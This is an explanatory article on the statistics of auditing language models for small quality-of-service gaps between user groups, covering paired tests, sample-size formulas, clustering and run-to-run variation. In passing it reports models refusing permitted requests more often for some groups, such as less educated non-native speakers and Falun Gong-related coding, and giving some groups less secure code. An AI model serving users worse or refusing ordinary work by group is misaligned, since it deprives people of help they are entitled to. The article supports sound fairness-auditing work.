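# Detecting small quality gaps between user groups in language model output: sample size, multiple comparisons and grader bias

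## What does it mean for a model to serve some users slightly worse, and how is that tested?

The prompt, which is the text a large language model responds to, often contains more than the user's request. It may include the user's name, notes from earlier conversations, or a line about the organisation that requested the work. Some of these details identify the user or client as a member of a group. If the reply contains more mistakes than it would have for the same request without those details, the model has served that user worse.

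Fairness researchers classify this as a quality-of-service harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines such harms as disparities in a model's usefulness to users from different sociodemographic groups. Testing needs a narrower concept, the *quality gap*, which is the difference in flaw rate between a model's responses for one group and its responses to the same tasks for a comparison group. A *flaw* is an event that a grader can count: a wrong answer, a serious security weakness or a missing required item. If 13% of one group's responses contain a flaw and 10% of the comparison group's do, the gap is three percentage points. Where graders give marks instead of a pass or fail, the gap is the difference in mean mark. The definition applies whatever the cause of the gap, and it excludes differences of tone that don't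 change the substance.

Users who get slightly worse replies can't detect the gap from their own experience. Someone who makes fifty requests should expect five flawed replies at a flaw rate of 10% and six at 12%. Over a million requests, the same two-point gap produces 20,000 extra flawed replies. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of how ChatGPT responds to users with different names. They argue that with hundreds of millions of users, subtle biases may matter in aggregate even if no single user detects them. This is a reason to test for small gaps, but it doesn't show that they are common or that anyone intends them. The same study found no statistically significant difference in response quality by the gender or race that a user's name suggests.

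### Turning quality into a number

Correctness is the easiest outcome to score. Testers compare multiple-choice answers with an answer key, and they check programs with unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and check the output. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) used unit tests to score solutions to 1,055 programming puzzles. A solution had to pass every hidden test, so a program that failed one test scored the same as a program that never ran. This scoring is crude, but it requires no judgement, so grader bias cannot affect it.

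Security is harder to test, because a program can do its job and still let an attacker in. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested each generated program twice, once with ordinary functional tests and once with an input built to trigger a particular weakness. The functional tests are needed because a program that does nothing would otherwise count as secure. If 80 of 100 programs work and 16 of those 80 fail the attack, then 16% of all programs are working but insecure, and 20% of the working ones are insecure. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

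Many studies use a method that takes less work, a scanner that searches the source code for known bad patterns without running it. Scanners miss many weaknesses. De Moura and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual review found it in 74%. The choice of tasks matters as much as the tool. When Gupta and colleagues scanned roughly 20,000 programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, they got 40 warnings, all of low severity, or about two for each version of the prompt. That is too few to compare groups. The tasks were algorithm puzzles, which give a program few chances to mishandle a password or a database.

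Completeness is the share of required items that a response contains, so measuring it requires a list of those items. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,813 everyday questions with about 15 checks each. A second language model grades each check as met, partly met, missed or contradicted. Separating missed checks from contradicted ones helps distinguish a cautious answer from a confidently false one. Omission was the main failure, with the best model missing 29% of the checks and contradicting 4%.

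A plain count of items can mislead. A good answer to a question about which dishes use a certain ingredient names several, but it doesn't have to include any particular dish, so Chen and colleagues turn such a list into a threshold ("at least two of the following") with extra credit for more. Items also differ in importance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a safety-critical omission should cap the whole score, because a medical response can cover the administrative points and leave out the advice to seek emergency care. Two groups could therefore receive the same share of items even if the responses to one group omit the most important ones.

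### The basic experiment

Labour economists used this design before language models existed. In correspondence audits, they send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. In the best-known audit, which Eloundou and colleagues cite as a model for their own work, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applications with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

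To audit a language model, a tester starts with a fixed set of tasks whose right answer does not depend on who is asking, such as writing a sorting algorithm. A tax question is unsuitable if the cue that signals the user's group also changes the country, because the right answer could then change too.

The tester then writes each task in two versions that are identical except for a *group cue*, the words that identify the user or client as belonging to a group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, added a sentence made of "I am" and one of 18 identities, and found that accuracy on a set of factual questions differed by up to 3.8% between identities. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) describes a subtler cue, a full name placed before an unchanged request in Spanish. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent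 Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group produce different average outcomes, so a measured gap depends on the cue as well as the group. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of introducing the user and kept the one that left the strongest traces of identity in the replies, which is a sensible way to find an effect but a poor guide to its size in ordinary use.

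Next, the model answers both versions, preferably several times each. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a sound program on one run and a broken one on the next. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a security company's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, used five runs per prompt, while Gupta and colleagues used one.

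Finally, a grader marks every response by the same rules, and the tester compares the two versions of each task in a *paired test*. Some tasks are much harder than others, and pairing keeps that variation from hiding a small effect of the cue. The informative cases are the *discordant pairs*, in which one response has a flaw and the other does not.

### Reading the result

In a hypothetical test, a tester gives a model each of 200 programming tasks twice, once unchanged and once with an added line stating that the client is a beekeepers' association. The results fall into four cells.

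| | Sound with the cue | Flawed with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Sound without the cue | 169 | 11 |
| Flawed without the cue | 5 | 15 |

The model produced 20 flawed programs (10%) without the cue and 26 (13%) with it, a measured gap of three percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 16 discordant pairs, in which only one of the two programs was flawed. The flawed program was the beekeeper's in 11 of these pairs and the one written without the cue in the other 5.

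The *null hypothesis* is that the cue makes no difference. If it is true, each discordant pair was equally likely to fall either way, like a tossed coin. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true. Sixteen coin tosses split 11 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 21% of the time, so p = 0.21. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and 0.21 is well above that. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

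The *standard error* describes how far the measured gap would typically be from the true one if the tester repeated the experiment with fresh tasks of the same kind. In a paired test with one run per version, it is roughly the square root of the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of tasks, which here is 4/200, or two points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, here from about −1 to +7 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of repeated experiments. This one is compatible with no gap, and also with a gap more than twice as large as the one measured.

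A test can report a gap where none exists (a *false positive*) or miss a real one (a *false negative*). The 0.05 threshold limits false positives to about one in twenty tests where there is no gap. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a gap of a stated size if it exists. If the beekeepers' true gap were three points, with discordant pairs as frequent as they are here, a test on 200 tasks would reach significance only about one time in four. A result of "no significant difference" from such a test is therefore almost no evidence that the gap is absent.

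The same arithmetic applies to real data from Gupta and colleagues, who described 18 different users to Gemini, including a junior, non-binary developer from India. With that description in the prompt, the model failed 78 puzzles that it had solved under a neutral prompt, and solved 40 that it had failed. The gap is 3.6 percentage points, barely larger than the beekeepers', but 118 discordant pairs on 1,055 tasks give p = 0.0007 and an interval of roughly 1.6 to 5.6 points.

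All 18 descriptions scored below the neutral prompt, by 1.5 points on average. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent comparisons would give, because every description was compared with the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run scored high by chance, all 18 descriptions would look worse by comparison.

### Refusals and unfinished replies

A model may also refuse to answer one group more often than another, and then the responses left to grade are no longer comparable. Suppose the model refuses 30 of the beekeepers' 200 tasks, including 14 of the 26 on which it would have produced a flawed program. The remaining 170 responses contain 12 flaws, a rate of 7%. The comparison group's rate is 10%, so the beekeepers seem better served even though they got no answer to 30 of their tasks.

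If each refusal is counted as a wrong answer, a drop in accuracy may consist entirely of refusals. Refusal rates can differ widely between groups. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, against 3.61% when no user was described. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the spiritual movement Falun Gong.

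Replies that break off halfway cause the same problem. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, often hit the limit on reply length while still reasoning, and 19.6% of its responses were missing, most of them on hard puzzles. The neutral prompt lost 275 of 1,055 replies, and the prompts with a user description lost between 177 and 228 each. The published pass rates are 36.7% for the neutral prompt and 41.2% on average for the others, an apparent advantage of 4.5 points for users who were described. Those rates match passes divided by all 1,055 puzzles, which implies that a missing reply counted as a failure. Dividing by finished replies instead gives about 49.6% and 51.0%, which shrinks the advantage to about 1.4 points. Most of the apparent advantage therefore seems to come from how often the model finished, not from better code. The second calculation may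 also be skewed, because the described users probably got replies to more of the hard puzzles. Gupta and colleagues list the missing replies as a possible source of selection bias.

The remedy is to report separate numbers for each group: the refusal rate, the rate of unfinished replies, and the flaw rate on tasks that the model answered in both versions. The flaw rate then compares the groups on the same tasks, but it leaves out any task that the model refused or didn't finish in either version. A report can also include a combined rate of "no usable answer", but that can't replace the separate numbers. The share of *working* programs that are insecure needs the same caution, because a cue that changes how many programs work also changes which ones the tester checks for security.

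### What can still go wrong

A tester who has dealt with refusals still faces noise, multiple comparisons and biased grading. Noise is the problem in the beekeeper example, where random variation between runs and between tasks can easily produce a three-point gap or hide one.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. Gupta and colleagues calculate that when no gap exists, 18 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold have a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive. Eight of their 18 comparisons for Gemini had p-values below 0.05, but only the one described above remained significant after correction for the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

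Answer keys and unit tests cover only some tasks. Another language model usually grades the rest, and its grading can be biased. When Eloundou and colleagues told their model grader which response had gone to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Testers can't always hide them, however, because the response itself may reveal the user's group. About 65% of the Gemini responses that Gupta and colleagues examined contained a greeting tied to the user's culture, such as "Hola" or "Namaste".

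## How many responses are needed to detect a small drop in quality?

With 200 tasks, the beekeepers' test was too small to distinguish a three-point gap from chance. A sample-size formula gives the number of tasks needed, based on the gap worth detecting, the usual flaw rate, the accepted risk of a false positive and the desired power. It is most useful before the model has produced any responses.

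### Two separate groups

In the simplest design, the two groups' responses come from different tasks, as when a company compares the logs of two sets of users. Let p₁ be the flaw rate in the comparison group, p₂ the flaw rate in the other group, and n the number of responses in each. The standard error of the measured gap is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is largest when the flaw rate is 50% and approaches zero as the rate nears 0% or 100%.

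To be significant at the 5% level, a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, a number that statisticians write as z_{α/2}. If the true gap sat exactly on that threshold, the test would miss it half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, and this second number is z_β. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of responses per group:

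n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

The first factor is 2.80², or about 7.85, whenever the tester uses 5% significance and 80% power.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Other group | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| Correct answers | 90% | 88% | about 3,840 |
| Correct answers | 90% | 89% | about 14,750 |
| Correct answers | 50% | 48% | about 9,800 |
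| Serious flaws | 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| Serious flaws | 1% | 1.5% | about 7,750 |

The number of responses needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. A one-point gap takes fewer responses to detect when flaws are rare (2,300 rather than 14,750), but at a base rate of 1% it doubles the risk. With 200 responses per group, the flaw rate would have to double from 10% to 20% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All these figures assume perfect grading and a single comparison. Grading errors usually increase the number of responses needed, as does the stricter threshold required when testing many groups.

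Even a well-known benchmark can be too small to detect a gap of about one point. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant, but the three smallest, at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not. Chandrahas had only overall scores and therefore had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired analysis, which compares models question by question, might have found some of those three gaps significant.

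A test that is too small can also mislead, because its estimates are often far too large or point the wrong way. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared methods for answering questions about long videos, first on 200 questions and then on 900. Three of the four differences between methods were larger on the 200 questions, by up to 3.8 times, and the fourth changed sign. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the 900, 35.8% of them reversed the direction of the effect found on the full set. The minimum detectable gap with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in that field typically report gains of 1 to 5.

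### Pairing the tasks

In a paired test only the discordant pairs count towards the gap. If d is the share of pairs that are discordant, the variance of the difference within a pair is d − gap², and the number of tasks needed is:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (d − gap²) / gap²

The model answers each task twice, so n tasks require 2n responses, the same total as n responses per group in the earlier design.

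| Gap | 5% of pairs discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 tasks | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

In the beekeepers' test, 8% of the pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a three-point gap takes about 690 tasks, and the smallest gap detectable with 200 tasks is about 5.5 points. By the same calculation, Gupta and colleagues could detect a gap of 2.9 points with 1,055 puzzles and about 11% discordance. Detecting their average shortfall of 1.5 points for any one user description would have taken about 3,900 puzzles, if the other descriptions produced discordant pairs at a similar rate.

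The standard significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Call the two kinds of discordant pair b (flawed only with the cue) and c (flawed only without it). The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example with 161 cancer patients. Doctors recorded whether each patient had a complete response to treatment before and after a further round of therapy. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one, so z = 10/√22 = 2.13 and p = 0.033. The formula does not include the other 139 patients, whose status did not change.

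The coin-toss calculation that gave p = 0.21 for the beekeepers is the exact version of this test. It gives p = 0.053 for the cancer patients. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version because it is too conservative. In their calculations, its false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, although the accepted rate was 5%. They recommend either the formula above or the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p version never exceeded the 5% rate in any of their 9,595 scenarios. For the beekeepers' 11 to 5 split, the formula gives p = 0.13 and mid-p gives p = 0.14, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level under any of the three versions.

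Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed only if the two results on a task agree more often than they would by chance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range in which d, the share of discordant pairs, should fall. The lower limit is the gap itself, which occurs when every discordant pair favors the same group. The upper limit is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, the share expected if the two results were independent. For flaw rates of 10% and 12%, the range is 2% to 19.6%. At 19.6%, the paired formula gives 3,840 tasks, the same number as for separate groups.

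If every task were equally hard, with for example a 10% chance of a flaw on each attempt, flaws in the two versions would be independent and pairing would not help. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, so pairing helps. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between models on public benchmarks and found that the paired formula required fewer questions than the two-group formula in every one, by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, all seven comparisons with a gap of two points or less had too few questions for 80% power, although one of the benchmarks had 10,042 questions.

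Kotawala also describes a mistake people can make with common power calculators. Several, including G*Power and R's pwr package, return the sample size for one of two separate groups. A user may then apply a textbook adjustment for pairing, multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the paired results, and get half the correct answer. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this method gives 515 tasks, while the paired formula gives 1,028.

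The tester rarely knows d in advance, but can estimate it from a pilot. The tester can also count discordant pairs partway through the test, without looking at which version was flawed, and adjust the number of tasks. The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter. If the tester enters the measured gap after the test instead, the resulting "power" adds no information beyond the p-value.

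### Variation between tasks and between repeated answers

Discordant pairs arise even if the cue has no effect, because a model's result can change from one run to the next. The self-disagreement rate measures how often this happens. Running each task several times averages out this run-to-run variation but not the variation between tasks, so a tester with a fixed budget needs to know which is larger.

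Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them. He treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and splits the score on each into two parts:

score = x + ε

Here x is the average score the model would get on that task if it answered infinitely many times, and ε is the random difference between one answer's score and that average. The variance of x reflects how much tasks differ, and only adding tasks can reduce its effect. The variance of ε, averaged over tasks, reflects how much repeated answers to the same task differ, and averaging the scores of K answers per task divides it by K.

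Miller works through a case in which task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the variance between repeated answers to the same task is 1/6. Collecting two answers per task instead of one cuts the total variance of the model's score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Collecting more can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance between tasks remains.

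For a comparison of conditions A and B the same split applies to the difference between them. Miller writes ω² for the variance, across tasks, of the true difference x_A − x_B, and σ_A² and σ_B² for the average variance between repeated answers in each condition. His formula for the number of tasks is:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / gap²

With one pass-or-fail answer per version, the bracketed term equals d − gap², so this formula is the paired formula with the discordance broken down by cause.

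In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and repeated answers don't vary. Detecting a three-point difference then takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. Assuming no variation between runs is reasonable for multiple-choice questions where the tester can read off the probability the model assigns to the right option, but not for programs or long answers. If σ_A² and σ_B² are each 1/6 instead of zero, a test with one answer per question needs almost 3,900 questions.

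His second example uses those values with 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. Answering 1,980 different questions once each would take the same number of responses as answering the 198 questions ten times, but would lower the minimum to 4.2.

Both examples contain a small error. Miller derives the 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between models, but those assumptions give 1/12. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of one-third. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the two detectable gaps in the second are 12.9 and 6.8 points. More important for a test of group cues, the second example implies that about 44% of pairs are discordant. With 10% discordance, 198 tasks answered once per version would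 be enough to detect a gap of 6.2 points.

How much repetition helps therefore depends on ω², which in a test of a group cue measures how much the cue's effect varies across tasks. When a model is compared with itself, the same tasks are hard in both conditions, so difficulty cancels out and ω² can be very small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both components for many pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers usually exceeded variation between tasks when the models were compared question by question. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software-repair tasks, the standard error from tasks was about a sixth of that from repeated answers.

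On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for significance if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem, according to Wang. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true difference equal to the threshold would reach significance only half the time. For 80% power, the difference needs to be about 1.4 times as large.

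Miller advises against reducing run-to-run variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. If tasks are spread evenly in difficulty and the model always gives its most likely answer, a task it would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% task becomes one it always gets wrong. The variance between tasks then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating each task no longer reduces the noise. Wang found the same shift on a code reasoning benchmark, where total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from differences between tasks at the lower temperature. Lowering the temperature also means testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

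### Why 50 tasks run five times are not 250 tasks

A tester with 50 tasks and five runs of each has 250 results, and it is tempting to enter n = 250 into the formulas. That would be right only if results from the same task were no more alike than results from different tasks. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With m results per task, the true variance of the average is larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

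design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. On about 80% of the problems, a given model passed all five runs or failed all five, so the last four runs only repeated the first result. The median correlation between runs on the same problem (ρ) was 0.744, which gives a design effect of almost 4. With that design effect, 250 results from 50 problems carry as much information as about 63 independent results, and a confidence interval that treats all 250 as independent is half as wide as it should be.

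Even a small correlation between results on the same task can greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many results per task. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgements, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items, about 133 per item. The correlation between scores on the same item (ρ) was 0.066, so the scores were worth about 870 independent ones.

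Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Wang's result differs because Wang compared two models on the same tasks, which cancels most of the variation in task difficulty. Zhou and colleagues studied the score of one model, where that variation remains however often the model runs.

It doesn't always cancel, though. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, gave models the same requested changes either as a plain list or as comments attached to the relevant lines of code, with those lines quoted. The experiment was paired, like a group-cue test, and used 36 tasks with 13 runs each. The design effects for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, the 468 pairs carried about as much information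 as 38 independent pairs. The attached comments helped that model a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others, so ω² was large. Lamberti concludes that adding tasks, rather than runs, would have raised the power.

The correct analysis uses *clustered standard errors*, treating the runs of each task as one cluster. For each run, the tester takes the difference between the two versions and subtracts the overall average difference. The ordinary formula squares these deviations and adds them up. The clustered formula adds the deviations within each task before squaring, then adds the squared totals. If five runs of a task all deviate by the same amount in the same direction, they contribute 25 times one squared deviation to the clustered formula but only 5 times to the ordinary one. If the five deviations scatter randomly around zero, they largely cancel, and the two formulas agree on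 average. When every task has the same number of runs, averaging the runs of each task and analysing the 50 averages gives practically the same result.

Clusters can come from related questions as well as from runs. Test sets often contain several questions about one passage, or one puzzle in several translations. On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones for a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times for a set of arithmetic problems translated into several languages. An audit that builds hundreds of tasks from a dozen templates has the same problem, because tasks from the same template form a cluster.

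Clustering by subject can increase the number of questions needed, even in very large tests. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark into its 14 subjects. Accounting for these groups raised the number of questions needed to detect a 6.6-point gap between one pair of models from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mostly from particular subjects. The estimate is rough because there are only 14 clusters, but resampling the subjects did not remove the effect.

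All of this assumes that the tester wants to generalize beyond the tasks in the test. If the claim is only about these 50 tasks, run-to-run variation is the only source of error, and the interval calculated from n = 250 is usually too wide. Zhou and colleagues found it was about twice as wide as it should be for a single model's score. Few auditors want to make such a narrow claim, because users' requests will almost never be among the 50.

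Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the number of responses, so it is worthwhile when an expert has to write and check each task. Suppose a cue produces a two-point gap with 10% discordance, the run variance is 0.09 and the task variance (ω²) is about 0.01. One run per version requires 1,950 tasks and 3,900 responses, while five runs require 540 tasks and 5,400 responses. Zhou and colleagues give a rule for the best number of runs, which is the square root of the product of two ratios: run variance to task variance, and the cost of a task to the cost of a run. In this example, the rule gives three runs if preparing a task costs as much as generating and grading one pair of responses. They also recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, because a single run cannot separate the two kinds of variance.

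### Gaps confined to a few tasks

A cue may have no effect on most tasks and a large effect on a few. If the flaw rate rises by 20 percentage points on 5% of tasks and stays the same on the rest, the average gap is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. A user who works only on the affected tasks experiences the full 20-point increase, but a test of the average has to be able to detect a 1-point gap.

This dilution greatly increases the number of responses needed. With separate groups and a flaw rate that rises from 10% to 11% overall, the test needs 14,750 responses per group. On the affected tasks alone, the rate rises from 10% to 30%, and 59 responses per group are enough. A tester who has to find those 59 tasks by drawing at random would need to draw about 1,180 tasks per group, which is still only about a twelfth of 14,750.

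Companies that run online experiments use the same method. If a new feature appears only to customers who open a certain page, analysts compare those customers alone and scale the result down to the whole population. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) puts the reduction in variance at roughly 20-fold when 5% of customers see the feature. The reduction in the example above is smaller because results vary more on the affected tasks, where the flaw rate is up to 30%.

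The method requires knowing which cases in both groups could have been affected. A website can log who opened the page, but there is no comparable record of whether a cue influenced a language model's response. The tester therefore has to choose the vulnerable category, such as programs that handle passwords, before seeing the results. Searching the results for the category with the largest gap will find one by chance, even if the groups don't actually differ. A tester with no category in mind can search half of the tasks for one and test it on the other half.

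Lamberti's experiment shows how an average can dilute a concentrated effect. For one model, the comments with quoted code raised the share of correct programs by 26 percentage points on average, but the gains were 23, 83 and 49 points in the three groups of longer files and zero in the three groups of shorter ones. Lamberti treats this breakdown as descriptive because each group held only six tasks, and with six tasks the smallest p-value his test can produce is 0.031, before correcting for the six comparisons. An audit that expects a gap concentrated in one category needs enough tasks in that category, however many it has in total.

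### Choosing tasks near the model's limit

Tasks that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no discordant pairs. If 80% of the tasks are like that, a two-point gap across all tasks is a ten-point gap among the other 20%, and 10% discordance becomes 50%. The paired formula then gives a sample size of about 385 tasks from that 20%, compared with 1,950 from the full set.

The gain depends on the cue having a larger effect on tasks of middling difficulty. Pass-or-fail results are noisiest there, so a two-point drop from 50% takes more responses to detect than a two-point drop from 90%. The cue plausibly multiplies the odds of a flaw by the same factor at every level of difficulty. If so, the factor that moves a flaw rate from 10% to 12% would move a rate of 50% to about 55%, and a rate of 1% to only about 1.2%. With separate groups, detecting these shifts takes roughly 3,840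 responses per group at 10%, 1,500 at 50% and 34,000 at 1%.

Testing only selected tasks makes the results less representative. A ten-point gap on those tasks is not the gap that users experience, and estimating the latter requires knowing how common such tasks are in ordinary use, which is often unknown. The selection can also exclude the harm under investigation. If a cue causes a model to make mistakes on simple requests that it otherwise always completes, a test made up of difficult puzzles will miss the problem. A sensible compromise is to use a difficult set to detect a gap and a representative set to estimate its size.

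The way tasks are selected can create a false gap. If the tester keeps the tasks that the model solved without the cue and compares those same successes with new runs that include it, the new runs will look worse even if the cue does nothing, because some of the original successes were lucky. The tester must therefore select the tasks in a separate pilot and then collect new answers to both versions for the test.

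Using very hard tasks doesn't remove the need for a large sample either. Wang considers the argument that a few such tasks are enough because a model can't solve them by luck. A single success is informative, but the expected result is failure, which provides little information. Once models begin to solve some of the tasks, their results vary as usual, and a small set of hard tasks is as noisy as any other small set.

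### Completeness as a graded score

Because completeness is a fraction and not a pass or fail, the formulas need a small change. Let s be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in score between the two versions. Then:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × s² / gap²

Suppose a tester wants to detect a two-point drop in completeness. If each response has 15 required items, that is about one extra missing item every three or four responses. In his pilot, Lamberti scored each program by the fraction of checks it passed, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.309. With that value, the tester needs n = 7.85 × 0.309² / 0.02², or about 1,870 tasks. Detecting a five-point drop would take about 300.

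The first figure is close to the 1,950 tasks that a pass-or-fail test needs at 10% discordance, so a graded score isn't automatically more sensitive. A graded score helps when the two versions differ by small amounts. If the difference is typically one and a half items out of 15, s is 0.1 and about 200 tasks are enough. Lamberti's value comes from a treatment that turned many failures into successes. A group cue would probably produce smaller differences, but only a pilot on the actual tasks can show whether it does.

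A tester can also avoid guessing s by stating the minimum detectable gap as a multiple of it. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, does this before any data exist. With 100 pairs, its minimum detectable gap is 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.32 after allowing for clusters. At Lamberti's value of s, those gaps are about 9 and 10 points.

The items in a response form a cluster, just as repeated runs do, because a response that omits one item often omits related ones. Two hundred responses with 15 items each therefore yield 3,000 judgements, but not 3,000 independent observations. If one item is critical, such as the advice to seek emergency care, the tester should score it separately as present or missing and use the pass-or-fail formula to calculate the sample size. Testing that item may need many more tasks than testing the average score.

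## How much do a model's answers vary when nothing about the user changes?

A model's results vary even between identical runs, so many of the discordant pairs in a paired test have nothing to do with the group cue. To estimate the *self-disagreement rate*, a tester runs one prompt several times and finds the share of all pairs of runs whose results differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If three of the ten responses are flawed, 3 × 7 = 21 pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, so the rate is 21/45, or 47%.

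When each run has a probability p of a flaw, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 2% when the flaw rate is 1%, 18% when it is 10% and 50% when it is 50%. A model that fails a task every time has a self-disagreement rate of zero on it, so a low rate doesn't show that the answers are good, only that they are consistent.

### Ten identical runs of sixteen medical cases

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for clinical agents, which are models that take a series of actions instead of giving one reply. They call the rate the instability floor and their test software FairMedAgent. For each of sixteen fictional patients, the model judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, received the results, decided on admission and intensive care, chose painkillers and planned the follow-up. They ran every case ten times without changing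 anything about the patient and recorded six yes-or-no decisions from each run.

The main model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at its provider's default settings. Sixteen cases, with six decisions per case and 45 pairs per decision, gave 4,320 comparisons. The answers differed in 374 of them, a self-disagreement rate of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

| Decision | Pairs of identical runs that differed |
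|---|---|
| Move the patient to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Rate the case as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit the patient | 14.2% |
| Flag caution about controlled substances | 17.9% |

The prompt gave no criteria for the last decision, so its high rate may reflect the vague question as much as inconsistency in the model. Excluding that decision, the overall rate is 6.8%. Later decisions also depended on the model's earlier ones, so their rates include disagreement carried over from previous steps.

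All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21. The disagreement rate is therefore sensitive to the choice of cases. An earlier attempt by Bellibatlu and colleagues with only four cases gave a rate of 13.6%, and even with sixteen cases the intervals for single decisions are wide.

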